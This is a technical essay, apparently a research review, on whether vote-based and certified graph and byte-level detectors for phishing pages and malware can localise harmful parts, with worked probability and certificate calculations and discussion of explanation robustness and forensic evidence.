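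All these results concern detection. Tian and colleagues claim that the votes also localise malicious regions, but they report no test of this. Their published algorithm returns a label and a score for the page and does not record which groups were in which batch. Good detection is weak evidence of good localisation because, as Carbonneau and colleagues explain, a model's accuracy on whole objects is a poor guide to its accuracy on their parts.

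In another experiment, WebGuard++ learned to separate course pages from other pages in a 1997 collection of university web pages. Its accuracy was close to 100% after two passes through the data. Course pages contain no harmful elements, so the design can classify pages extremely well without localising any harm.

Researchers could check how often the votes identify the right group on pages with hand-marked harmful elements, and compare the result with the 20% expected from choosing at random among five groups.

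### What the votes can show

The logic for interpreting such votes dates to the 1940s, when the US army wanted to screen recruits for syphilis (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A laboratory could pool blood from several recruits and test the mixture once instead of testing each man separately. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive result means only that at least one of them is infected. In WebGuard++, each group of nodes corresponds to a recruit and each batch of four groups to a pool.

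Suppose that exactly one group is harmful and that the model makes no mistakes, so it classifies a batch as malicious exactly when the batch contains that group. This relies on the multiple-instance assumption that harm can come from a single part. Four of the five possible batches contain the harmful group, so each round has an 80% chance of including it. Tian and colleagues calculate that the chance of all five rounds missing it is $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, and conclude that the draws cover the page almost completely.

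But WebGuard++ needs two malicious votes, so it also misses the page if only one round includes the harmful group:

$$P(\text{miss}) = 0.2^5 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^4 = 0.00032 + 0.0064 \approx 0.67\%$$

This is 21 times the published figure, though still small compared with the 2.4% of malicious pages that WebGuard++ missed on MTLP.

Finding the harmful group is harder than detecting the page. If an analyst knows that exactly one group is harmful, any benign vote is enough to identify it, because the four groups in that batch must be harmless and the harmful one must be the group that the draw omitted. At least one of the five rounds omits the harmful group in $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67.2%, of runs.

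In the other runs, all five votes are malicious. Each vote rules out only the omitted group, so the analyst can identify the harmful group only if the draws omitted all four harmless ones. This happens in 240 of the 3,125 equally likely sequences of five draws, or 7.7%. The analyst can therefore identify the harmful group in about 75% of all runs. In the rest, at least two groups remain under suspicion.

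Leaving out each of the five groups exactly once would always find the harmful one. The batch without the harmful group would get a benign vote and the other four would get malicious votes, so WebGuard++ would also classify the page as malicious every time. This takes five calls to the model, the same number as the random draws. Random draws make more sense with 50 groups, where leaving out each one would take 50 calls.

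In principle, three calls are enough to find a single harmful group among five. Aldridge and colleagues explain that $n$ yes-or-no results can distinguish at most $2^n$ possibilities, so two results are too few and three may be enough. For example, the first call could test groups 1, 3 and 5 together, the second groups 2 and 3, and the third groups 4 and 5. Each harmful group would produce a different pattern of votes, and three benign votes would mean that no group is harmful. However, if the model makes a single mistake, the votes could point to the wrong group.

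#### Two harmful groups

The fake bank page has two harmful elements, the form and the script. MD5 happens to put both in group 3, but a random assignment would put them in the same group only one time in five. When they fall in different groups, every batch of four groups contains at least one of them. All five votes are then malicious whichever two groups are harmful, so the votes can't show where the harmful elements are.

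An analyst who wrongly assumed there was only one harmful group could reach a false conclusion. In 38% of runs, the draws omit exactly four different groups, and the analyst would single out the fifth by the reasoning above. That group is harmful only 40% of the time, no better than picking one of the five at random.

The next table shows the votes with each group left out in turn. Groups 3 and 4 are each harmful alone in the middle column, and harmful only together in the last column.

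| Group left out | Only group 3 is harmful | Groups 3 and 4 are each harmful | The harm needs groups 3 and 4 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 2 | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 3 | benign | malicious | benign |
| 4 | malicious | malicious | benign |
| 5 | malicious | malicious | malicious |

These votes amount to a deletion test on groups, and they have its usual weakness. When a page has two harmful groups, leaving one out doesn't change the vote if the other is enough to decide it.

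### Hashed groups and connected regions

Even a correctly identified group may not help an analyst much, because the hash function assigns nodes to groups regardless of where they are on the page. On a page with 1,000 nodes, each group contains about 200. An edge is kept only if both its ends are in the same group, so each group keeps about 40 of the page's 999 edges. Since the DOM is a tree, 200 nodes with 40 edges form about 160 separate pieces. A tool that drew a box around each piece would mark elements all over the page. The analyst could skip 80% of the nodes, but if only one node was harmful, the highlight's precision would be 0.5%.

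Hashing also separates elements that belong together. With five groups, the chance that a form, its password field and its button all fall into the same group is $1/5 \times 1/5$, or 4%. Such combinations often reveal phishing. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) presents a detector designed to recognise relationships between tags, such as a deceptive login form together with a misleading page title or a suspicious link.

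Other work on dividing graphs reports similar problems. Xia and colleagues warn that dividing a graph into many subgraphs can lose local structure. According to *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025), subgraphs that don't overlap are so sparse that an explainer has trouble finding the important edges.

This loss of structure may also explain a result that Tian and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. When they deleted each edge with a probability of 50%, WebGuard++'s results hardly changed, while three ordinary graph networks did much worse. Hashing into five groups already removes about 80% of the edges, so WebGuard++ may have learned to do without them.

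Tian and colleagues introduced the groups to stop benign nodes from diluting the signal from threatening ones. This works if the page has one threatening node, which is then one of about 200 nodes instead of 1,000, but not if it has many, because hashing spreads them evenly and leaves their share of each group roughly the same as their share of the page. With 20 threatening nodes, there is about a 94% chance that every group contains at least one. If one such node were enough for a malicious vote, all five votes would then be malicious.

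One good defence of hashing is that WebGuard++ combines the vectors of four groups before it votes, so it can still detect a form in one group and a password field in another. This helps, but if the harm depends on three nodes in three different groups, a batch contains all three only 40% of the time. Even an error-free model would then produce fewer than two malicious votes in about 34% of runs and classify the page as benign.

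The other reply is to repeat the procedure with several hash functions. If a single node is responsible, it will be in the harmful group every time, while the other nodes in that group keep changing. The number of nodes common to all the harmful groups falls from about 200 after the first hashing to 40, 8 and then 2 or 3. Each group is left out once per hashing, so narrowing down 1,000 nodes this far takes 20 calls to the model. This finds one harmful node efficiently, but it doesn't help when the harm comes from a combination of nodes that hashing keeps separating.

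A more natural fix is to make each group a connected subtree. The fake bank page divides easily into five branches: the logo, the form with its fields and button, the script, the help text and the footer. A malicious vote on the form's branch would give an analyst a single unit to inspect. Song and colleagues argue that the DOM suits graph networks because its tree structure lets a network learn how elements depend on one another. Connected groups would preserve many of those relationships.

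Connected groups have drawbacks too. Many pages put nearly everything inside one container, so a program would have to split large branches, and a split in the wrong place could still separate a form from its button. Group sizes would also be less even than with hashing. An element's position in the tree affects which group it joins, so an attacker could change the groups by rearranging the page. Hashing fixed node identifiers avoids this, which matters for the proofs in *GNNCert* but much less for locating a form.

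### The URL in every vote

WebGuard++ combines the URL with every batch, so leaving out a group never removes the URL. If the URL alone is enough for a malicious vote, all five votes will be malicious even if every element on the page is harmless. The analyst would see the same result as with two harmful groups.

PMANet's accuracy suggests that this could happen often, since it classified 97.60% of the MTLP pages correctly using only the URL. The URLs in such collections may also be too easy to tell apart. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) points out that the Alexa ranking lists only the home pages of websites, while OpenPhish lists full URLs with paths. MTLP draws on both. If most of its benign URLs are home pages, a detector could do well by checking whether the URL has anything after the domain name.

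Training on whole-page labels could make the problem worse. Some batches from a phishing page don't contain the harmful group but are still labelled "malicious". To predict that label, the model has to use something else, such as the URL, which is in every batch. Xia and colleagues found that training on subgraphs made their votes more robust, because the model more often gave each subgraph the correct label for the whole graph. But votes can locate the harm only if they differ, so a model that labels every batch from a phishing page "malicious" can't show where the harm is.

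A model given two inputs can learn mostly from the easier one. *UniMod* (2026) reports an example among models that diagnose glaucoma and other conditions from images and written reports. In one comparison, a model that combined both inputs reduced its training error to 0.026, while the error of its image branch was still 0.774. The model had learned to diagnose from the text but had learned little from the images. Nobody has measured whether the same thing happened in WebGuard++.

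However, the URL is legitimate evidence, since only the domain distinguishes a perfect copy of a bank's page from the original. WebGuard++'s lead at strict false-positive rates also suggests that the HTML helped, though its new way of processing URLs could account for part of that lead.

Experiments with language models are less helpful to this defence than they first appear. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), adding the URL and a screenshot to the HTML improved the results of five of six models by 14% to 23%. But every model did better with the screenshot alone than with all three inputs, so the improvement probably came from the screenshot, not the URL.

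The simplest fix is to report scores instead of votes. Suppose the URL pushes all five scores above the threshold, with four batches scoring 0.97 and the batch without group 3 scoring 0.81. All five votes are the same, but the lower score without group 3 suggests that group 3 contributed something.

A stronger check is to run the batches again without the URL. *PhishLang* suggests that a model can classify pages well from HTML alone. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh trained it only on HTML from the Phishpedia collection, and it classified 96% of held-out pages correctly. But *PhishLang* processes selected tags from the whole page, so a model that receives only some hashed groups would probably do worse. WebGuard++ would also need training without the URL, because otherwise a missing URL would be an unfamiliar input and the votes might be uninformative. *UniMod* gives each input its own training signal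 for a similar reason, and its performance drops much less when one input is missing.

Withholding the URL makes a perfect copy of the bank's page look benign, so the vote without the URL should supplement the normal vote. If the two votes agree, the HTML was enough for the verdict. If only the normal vote is malicious, the cause is either the URL alone or its combination with the page.

Swapping the inputs can separate these two causes. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tests models that process both images and sound by exchanging each input with that of another example, in all four combinations. The same method would work with the URLs and HTML of one phishing page and one benign page. Let $f(u, h)$ be the detector's score, where $u$ and $h$ are 1 if the URL and the HTML come from the phishing page and 0 if they come from the benign one. The average effect of the URL is

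$$E_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big] + \big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]\Big)$$

and the effect of the HTML, $E_H$, is the same with the roles reversed. The URL's share is $|E_U| / (|E_U| + |E_H|)$. Here is an invented example:

| | Phishing HTML | Benign HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Benign URL | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The URL's average effect is 0.825 and the HTML's is 0.075, so the URL's share is about 92%. It would be misleading to give any element of this page as the reason for the alarm. The difference between the two brackets in the formula shows how much the URL's effect depends on the HTML. Here it is only −0.05. A large positive difference would mean that the detector responds to the combination of URL and HTML, as it should for a login form on the wrong domain.

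### Overlapping batches

The five votes share most of their evidence, so together they are less trustworthy than five independent votes would be. Any two different batches of four groups have three groups and the URL in common. The random draws can also repeat a batch, which then gets the same vote again. On average, five rounds contain about 3.4 different batches.

Repeated batches can turn one mistake into a false alarm. Suppose the model wrongly flags exactly one of the five possible batches from a benign page. WebGuard++ draws that batch at least twice in 26% of runs, and two malicious votes are enough to flag the page. If it used each batch exactly once, the page would receive only one malicious vote and be classified as benign.

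There is a standard formula for correlated votes, which *Odds Law* (2026) derives. 

It gives the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated votes are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two votes. If it is 0.5, five votes are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and if it is 0.9, to about 1.1. More rounds would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed $1/\gamma$. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) reaches the same limit with a rougher calculation. Nobody has published the correlation between WebGuard++'s votes, but it is probably high.

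Correlation also weakens the two-vote rule's protection against false alarms. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of the batches from benign pages. If its mistakes were independent, only about 0.1% of benign pages would get two or more malicious votes. If the mistakes always occurred together, for example because an unusual URL affects every batch, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%.

For localisation, however, the overlap is partly an advantage. When two batches share three groups and the URL, a difference between their votes must come from the groups they don't share. Overlapping batches therefore make it easier to see the effect of one group, although they add little confidence in the verdict.

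Smaller batches would make the votes less alike and also solve the problem of two harmful groups. In the extreme case, the model judges each group alone. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) notes that testing $n$ items separately identifies any number of defective ones in $n$ tests, so five calls would find every group that is harmful by itself. All five votes would still share the URL unless the model also ran without it.

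Judging each group alone hides the rest of the page from the model, so even an error-free model would call two groups benign if they were harmful only together. A detector could combine both designs by judging each group alone and then judging the page with each group left out in turn, for a total of ten calls. Two groups that are each harmful would then get malicious votes alone. Two groups that are harmful only together would get benign votes alone, but leaving out either one would also turn the vote on the rest of the page benign.

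Ten calls may be too slow for every page a browser opens, since *PhreshPhish* puts the practical limit for live detection at a few hundred milliseconds. But the detector could run them only after an alarm, when an analyst will spend much longer on the page anyway. The model will also make mistakes. If it judges each batch correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten votes will be right on only about 60% of pages, so the analyst should treat the pattern as a lead to check against the HTML.

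## Explanations under attack and the guarantees voting can give

A highlighted part is worth checking against the HTML because the detector can make mistakes, and because a phisher can alter a page so that the detector still flags it but highlights the wrong part. If the fraud team reads only what the tool highlights, a highlight on the footer protects the phisher's form almost as well as avoiding detection.

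*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) defines an explanation method as robust if similar inputs get similar explanations. It measures the worst case:

$$\mu(x) = \max_{z \in N_r(x)} D\big(g(x), g(z)\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, $D$ measures how much two explanations differ, and $N_r(x)$ contains every input within distance $r$ of $x$ that gets the same verdict. A robust method has a low $\mu$. Robustness differs from agreement between two runs on an unchanged file, but it also provides little evidence of faithfulness.

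### The same verdict with a different explanation

Researchers found this weakness in image classifiers before they looked for it in graphs. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) gives an example in which a change too small to see leaves a photograph's label as "dog" but makes the explanation look completely different. Averaging the explanations from three methods made them harder to manipulate.

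Graphs have the same problem. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, changed two edges per graph. They left all the originally marked edges in place and accepted only altered graphs that still got the correct label. They then counted how many of the originally marked edges the explainer had stopped marking. These are the results for MUTAG, a collection of molecules:

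| Explainer | Marked edges lost after two random changes | Marked edges lost after two chosen changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 64.8% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 69.9% |

Random changes already alter the explanations a lot, so part of the effect is ordinary instability. Deliberate changes add another 20 to 44 percentage points. Shokouhinejad and colleagues' consistency test on malware graphs used only random deletions, so its mostly narrow ranges don't show how stable those explanations would be under a deliberate attack.

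Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), a separate group, reached the same result in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* with full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer. They altered graphs to mislead PGExplainer, and the same graphs also misled three other explainers, including GNNExplainer.

The explainer may not always be at fault. Suppose a page has the login form but no logo, and detector B, which needs only one of the two, flags it. If the phisher adds the logo, B still flags the page, but an explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient part may now highlight the logo instead of the form. That explanation is correct for the new page, yet it would count as a successful attack. Li, Geisler and colleagues assume, as a hypothesis, that small changes which preserve the prediction very probably also preserve what the model has learned to use. Whether the explainer is at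 fault matters less to an investigator, because the form is no longer highlighted either way.

Neither experiment used malware or phishing pages, and recent malware work often leaves the question open. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), for instance, lists manipulated explanations as a limitation but does not test for them.

### Votes from separate pieces

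Defences that work against known attacks have often failed against new ones, so some researchers instead prove that no change up to a certain size can alter a verdict. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the largest size it covers is the certified perturbation size.

GNNCert, by Xia and colleagues, obtains certificates for graphs by voting. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes and extends the procedure. GNNCert joins the names of each edge's two ends and applies the hash formula that WebGuard++ uses for nodes, which assigns the edge to one of $T$ groups. The edges in each group form one piece of the graph. A classifier labels each piece separately, and a majority vote decides the label of the whole graph. An edge's group depends only on its two ends, so adding or deleting one edge changes one piece and at most one vote.

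The certificate follows from the gap between the votes. Suppose the winning label has $n_a$ votes and the other has $n_b$. In the worst case, each of $M$ changed edges takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the loser. The verdict is safe as long as

$$n_a - M > n_b + M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

With 50 votes for malicious and 20 for benign, the bound is 29/2 rounded down, or 14 changed edges. After 14 changes the vote is at worst 36 to 34. A fifteenth could make it 35 to 35, and the malicious verdict would then hold only if ties count as malicious.

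This holds with certainty, whichever edges the attacker changes and whatever method they use. But it protects false alarms as well as correct ones. The number of changes tolerated is also small for a web page, where a phisher can easily add 15 elements. Even a unanimous vote of 70 pieces tolerates only 34 changed edges, and raising that limit requires splitting the graph into more pieces, each containing less of it.

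Changing a node can alter more votes than changing an edge. The body of the fake bank page touches five of the page's eight edges, so altering its description could change five votes. AGNNCert's second version replaces each edge with two arrows, one in each direction, and puts all the arrows that leave a node into the same piece. A changed node then alters at most one vote, however many connections it has.

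Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a detector provably classifies correctly, even under attack. For classifying whole graphs, Li and Wang report about 60% when an attacker may change ten edges or nodes. One of their larger tests used 10,900 pieces of vulnerable C++ code, which is closer to malware than most graph data but is not malware. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same vote-gap argument to tampering with the training graphs.

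### Batches that share pieces

WebGuard++ uses GNNCert's hashing, but its votes are not separate because each batch contains four of the five groups. If all five votes on a page are malicious and the phisher changes one element, every vote can change except those from batches that leave out the element's group. WebGuard++ needs two malicious votes to raise the alarm, so the alarm is guaranteed to survive the change only if at least two batches leave out that group.

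A guarantee would require omitting each of the five groups twice, which takes ten omissions, but five rounds provide only five. WebGuard++ therefore can't certify any page against even one changed element. Ten rounds that omitted each group twice would cover changes within a single group, but not changes in two groups, because every batch contains at least one of any two groups. A change to the URL could alter all the votes.

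Sharing does not always destroy the guarantee completely. If each edge takes part in at most $d$ votes, the bound becomes

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - 1}{2d} \right\rfloor$$

At $d = 4$, the vote of 50 to 20 tolerates 3 changed edges instead of 14. WebGuard++ has too few votes to withstand that reduction.

A detector can also draw many random batches and accept a statistical guarantee. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each Windows program by 2,381 numbers in groups of about 50. For each of 50 votes, their system sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds noise to some of the remaining numbers, so each vote uses about four fifths of the input, as in WebGuard++. They then use a Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, to estimate the share of malicious votes over all possible random versions. If all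 50 votes are malicious, the 95% interval puts that share above about 93%.

Such a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also holds only for limited changes to the 2,381 numbers, not to the program itself, where one edit can change many of the numbers at once. The votes can't locate any code, because a group of numbers doesn't correspond to a place in the file.

### XGNNCert: voting on the explanation

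A certified verdict can still have a fragile explanation. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* presents XGNNCert, in which the pieces vote on the important edges as well as on the label:

1. XGNNCert hashes the graph's edges into $T$ groups, 70 by default.
2. It does the same with the complete graph, which has an edge between every two nodes, and adds about 30% of those groups to each piece.
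3. The pieces vote on the label.
4. An ordinary explainer scores the edges in every piece that voted with the majority. An edge gets that piece's vote if its score is in the top 30% there.
5. The $k$ real edges with the most votes become the explanation.

The complete graph depends only on which nodes exist, so one changed edge still alters only one piece.

The method fails without the extra edges. The next table gives the share of marked edges that were correct, with PGExplainer as the ordinary explainer. In the first three datasets, the correct edges form a shape planted in an artificial graph, and in the last two they form a known part of a molecule.

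| Correct part | PGExplainer alone | Disjoint pieces | Pieces with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| House shape | 74.0% | 5.3% | 72.5% |
| Diamond shape | 74.5% | 4.5% | 72.9% |
| Wheel shape | 62.9% | 4.2% | 57.1% |
| Benzene ring | 55.2% | 10.2% | 46.8% |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 53.1% | 9.6% | 37.3% |

With disjoint pieces, each edge is in only one piece and can get at most one vote. The artificial graphs have about 15 edges for 70 pieces, so most pieces are empty and most of the others contain a single edge. Nearly all the edges then tie, and XGNNCert breaks ties by an edge's number. This probably explains why accuracy on the house graphs was far below the roughly 39% expected from picking edges at random. With the added edges, each edge is in about 21 pieces, which is enough for real differences in vote counts to appear.

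XGNNCert's result on the wheel dataset may be little better than chance. A wheel has eight edges and the average graph in that dataset has 14, so marking eight edges at random would be right about 57% of the time, the same as XGNNCert. Chance accuracy may be somewhat lower, since graphs that contain a wheel could be larger than average.

#### The guarantee

XGNNCert's theorem gives the number of changed edges $M$ for which at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ marked edges stay marked. The competitors are the unmarked edges in the graph and the $M$ highest-voted edges that an attacker could add. Let $l$ be the marked edge with the $\lambda$-th most votes, and $h_M$ the competitor with the $(k - \lambda + 1)$-th most. The guarantee holds if the verdict is safe and

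$$n_l - n_{h_M} + \mathbb{1}[l < h_M] > 2M$$

where $n$ counts an edge's votes and the middle term is 1 if $l$ would win a tie. If fewer than $\lambda$ marked edges survived, at least $k - \lambda + 1$ competitors would have taken their places, so it is enough to keep $h_M$ below $l$. Each changed edge can take at most one vote from $l$ and give at most one to $h_M$.

Suppose three marked edges have 20, 17 and 9 votes, and the strongest competitors have 8, 5 and 4. Ignoring ties:

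| Marked edges that must survive | Votes compared | Changed edges tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 20 and 4 | 7 |
| 2 of 3 | 17 and 5 | 5 |
| 3 of 3 | 9 and 8 | 0 |

A promise to keep part of the explanation can thus be strong even if there is none for the whole of it.

On the house graphs, XGNNCert guarantees that at least 2 of 5 true edges stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 edges are changed, which is a lot for graphs with about 15 edges. But the guarantee is relative to the explanation before the attack, so the edges that stay are true only if XGNNCert had marked true edges in the first place. About 27% of the edges it marked on this dataset were wrong. The paper's list of datasets also gives the house six edges, not five.

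Under the two-edge attack from *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, XGNNCert lost between 0% and 7.4% of its marked edges, while V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee, lost between 48% and 84%.

None of these graphs came from malware or phishing pages, where two of the theorem's assumptions may well fail. The theorem assumes that the attacker adds no nodes, but adding an element to a page or a block to a program adds a node. It also assumes that the attacker deletes none of the marked edges, but a malware author who rewrites the harmful routine may delete some.

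The third problem is scale. About 18% of possible edges are real in the house graphs, but a page with 1,000 nodes has 999 real edges out of 499,500 possible, or 0.2%. Each piece would contain about 150,000 edges, nearly all of them invented, and the explainer would have to find the login form among them.

### Chunks of a program

For programs read as bytes, the pieces can be stretches of the file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector on single chunks taken from random places in each file. The detector then classifies a new file by majority vote over consecutive chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, with ties counting as malicious. According to Giri and colleagues, a 2023 system called DRSM had already applied a similar scheme to MalConv.

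An attacker who overwrites $p$ bytes in a row can touch at most $\Delta = \lceil p/z \rceil + 1$ chunks of $z$ bytes. If $n_m$ chunks vote malicious and $n_b$ benign, the malicious verdict is safe if

$$n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta \ \text{ (overwritten bytes)}, \qquad n_m \ge n_b + \Delta \ \text{ (inserted bytes)}$$

Inserted bytes do half as much damage because they can add benign votes but don't remove malicious ones. This holds only if the insertion doesn't shift the rest of the file across chunk boundaries, so the system first pads every section to a whole number of chunks.

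If a file's 100 chunks vote 70 to 30, the gap of 40 allows $\Delta = 20$, so the verdict survives overwriting any 9,728 consecutive bytes. The limit for inserted bytes is 19,968. But changing one byte in each of 21 chunks could be enough to reverse the verdict.

Randomised deletion is better suited to scattered changes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses MalConv to classify many copies of a file, each with random bytes deleted, and combines the results by vote. It reached a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. As with other randomised schemes, the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Because the deleted bytes are spread over the whole file, no vote corresponds to a particular part of it.

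Chunk voting with 512-byte chunks lowered MalConv's accuracy on test files only slightly, from 97.0% to 96.1%. The chunk version's certified accuracy was 93.5% when an attacker could overwrite a tenth of the file and 62.5% when the attacker could overwrite two fifths. On 500 malicious files altered by a combination of known evasion techniques, the chunk version detected 85.2% and ordinary MalConv detected 33.0%.

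Gibert and colleagues also suggest that the chunk votes could show analysts which part of a file contains the malicious code. Their evidence is pictures from two malware families, in which files from the same family have similar score patterns. They did not compare the high-scoring chunks with code known to be malicious, so the patterns could instead come from an icon, a compiler or a packer that the family's files share.

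### Why a strong majority makes a poor map

The certified accuracy figures are evidence against using chunk votes as localisation. A correct classification is certain to survive having two fifths of the file overwritten only if at least 90% of the file's chunks vote for the correct label. This was true of 62.5% of the test files. If the proportion was similar among malicious files, a tool that highlighted every chunk voted malicious would highlight at least 90% of the file in about three out of five of them. This might be right for a packed program, since the payload can fill most of the file. In most other programs, the highlighted area would include headers, images and ordinary library code.

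The conflict is built into majority voting. To certify a malicious verdict against $M$ altered votes, a detector needs at least $(T + 2M + 1)/2$ malicious votes from its $T$ pieces. If only $h$ pieces contain anything harmful, the precision of those votes as localisation can't exceed

$$\frac{2h}{T + 2M + 1}$$

When two of a page's 70 pieces contain the form and the script, a certificate for 14 changes requires at least 48 harmless pieces to vote malicious, which limits precision to about 4%. If every piece voted correctly about its own content, the vote would be 68 to 2 for benign, and the detector would miss the page.

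Gibert and colleagues' chunks and XGNNCert's pieces also get the label of the whole file or graph, so training pushes their votes towards agreement, as it may in WebGuard++. A phishing kit's layout or a compiler's traces occur throughout the input, so they would help a model predict that label even from harmless pieces. A majority certificate therefore favours widespread shortcuts over localised evidence.

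XGNNCert avoids part of this problem by voting on edges, which lets it single out a few edges even when most pieces agree on the label. But it still needs that agreement to reach a verdict, and it certifies only that the marked edges stay marked, whether or not they do harm.

A guarantee can also come from a detector's design instead of a majority vote. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses 40 features, such as the number of sections, that an attacker without the source code can increase but not easily reduce. The detector's score never falls when a feature rises, so increasing them can't turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. The paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to one of this kind after a suitable transformation of its features. One strong sign of malice is enough for the guarantee, but a count of sections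 doesn't identify a location in the file.

Applying the same principle to separate pieces gives the highest-score rule from multiple instance learning, under which one malicious piece is enough for an alarm. More generally, a detector could require $t$ malicious votes, and an alarm with $n_m$ such votes would survive changes to $n_m - t$ of them. At $t = 1$, the page with two harmful pieces keeps its alarm if the phisher disguises either one, and the votes can still mark the right places. As with single nodes, this rule raises more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, with independent errors, about half of all benign pages with 70 pieces would set off an alarm.

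## Forensic value: from highlighted part to evidence

Even a highlight that survives tampering shows only what the detector responded to. An investigator usually has to convince people who have never used the detector, and so needs an exact location in the file or page, a result that others can repeat, a preserved copy of the input, and a claim that those people can check without the detector.

The Shapley value of 0.4 for the login form on the fake bank page would mean little to a bank or a judge, and nobody can check it without the detector. But anyone who can read HTML can check in a minute that, in a saved copy of bank-login.example, the form sends the user name and password to collector.example.

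The Shapley value is a lead that suggests where to look first, while the form's address is evidence for a claim about the page itself. Designers of forensic tools now make the same distinction. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* presents explanations as a guide to inspection, "not as evidence in their own right". *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which describes a system for finding malware in copies of computer memory, warns against treating such explanations as causal proof.

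### From a moved score to a harmful part

An analyst who treats a highlight as evidence of harm is reasoning roughly like this:

1. This part moved the detector's score.
2. In this file, the score tracks harm and not a shortcut.
3. Therefore, this part does harm.

A deletion test with a random baseline can support the claim that the highlighted part moved the score. The claim fails if the explainer suits the detector badly, and an explainer that works well on one detector can be useless on another. In *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security*, Lukas and Garcia overwrote features in the order an explanation ranked them and counted how many changes it took to flip the verdict of a detector of malicious network traffic. For a random forest, LIME's ranking took 1.5 changes on average, SHAP's took 5.2 and a random ranking took 8.7. For another tree-based model, SHAP's ranking took 35.0 changes,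 worse than the random ranking's 27.5. Investigators often have only one sample, and Lukas and Garcia add that choosing an explainer based on a single sample is prone to high variance.

High accuracy on new files is evidence that a detector's score tracks harm across files in general, but the score for a particular file may come from a header or a phishing kit's layout. The link between score and harm also weakens as malware changes. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization* cites an Android detector whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. It proposes a system that would flag files and weeks that no longer resemble the detector's earlier data.

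The same system would also translate the highest-scored features into known attack techniques and compare these with the techniques already tagged in the file:

$$C = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of techniques that the explanation suggests and $B$ is the set in the file's tags. If the explanation suggests three techniques and the tags list five, with two in common, $C$ is 4/8, or 0.5. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value shows only that the explanation is plausible, as the designers acknowledge, because the tags can be wrong too.

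Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a part can be a reliable sign of harm without causing any. A bank's logo on the wrong domain affects Phishpedia's verdict and indicates phishing, but the logo itself doesn't steal anything. The analyst must also assume that the part causes the harm, and training on whole-file labels doesn't require a detector to separate causes from signs. If each of these three assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, all three would hold only about half the time.

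The analyst therefore has to examine the highlighted part itself, by reading the function, running the program or following the form's address. Once this check confirms that the part is malicious, the premises about the detector no longer matter, because a form that sends passwords to a stranger does so whether or not the detector responded to it.

### When a fallible pointer is worth having

Arguably, a pointer doesn't have to be right every time if it saves enough reading. For example, the hypothetical tool marks 50 of a program's 1,000 functions, including 8 of the 10 malicious ones. An analyst who reads functions in random order reaches the first malicious one after 91 functions on average, but after about 6 if they start with the marked ones. At two minutes per function, the marks cut the average search from three hours to 11 minutes, although 84% of them are wrong.

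If all 50 marks were wrong, the analyst would lose about an hour and a half. So if the tool either works this well or fails completely on any given file, it saves time overall when it works on more than about 35% of files.

This is a good argument for using fallible pointers, but only when the analyst needs to find just one harmful part, which is enough to confirm an alarm. An analyst who needs to find every harmful part would still have to read the 950 unmarked functions to be sure of finding the other two. The argument also holds only if the analyst keeps looking when the marked functions turn out to be harmless, instead of concluding that the whole file is harmless.

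### Sorting alerts

An imprecise highlight can still help analysts decide which alerts to investigate first. An explanation that makes a real attack look harmless is a more serious problem, because nobody may look at that alert again.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's AI agent for sorting reported emails on 167 professional analysts, who judged 25 emails each. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it considered malicious placed first. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

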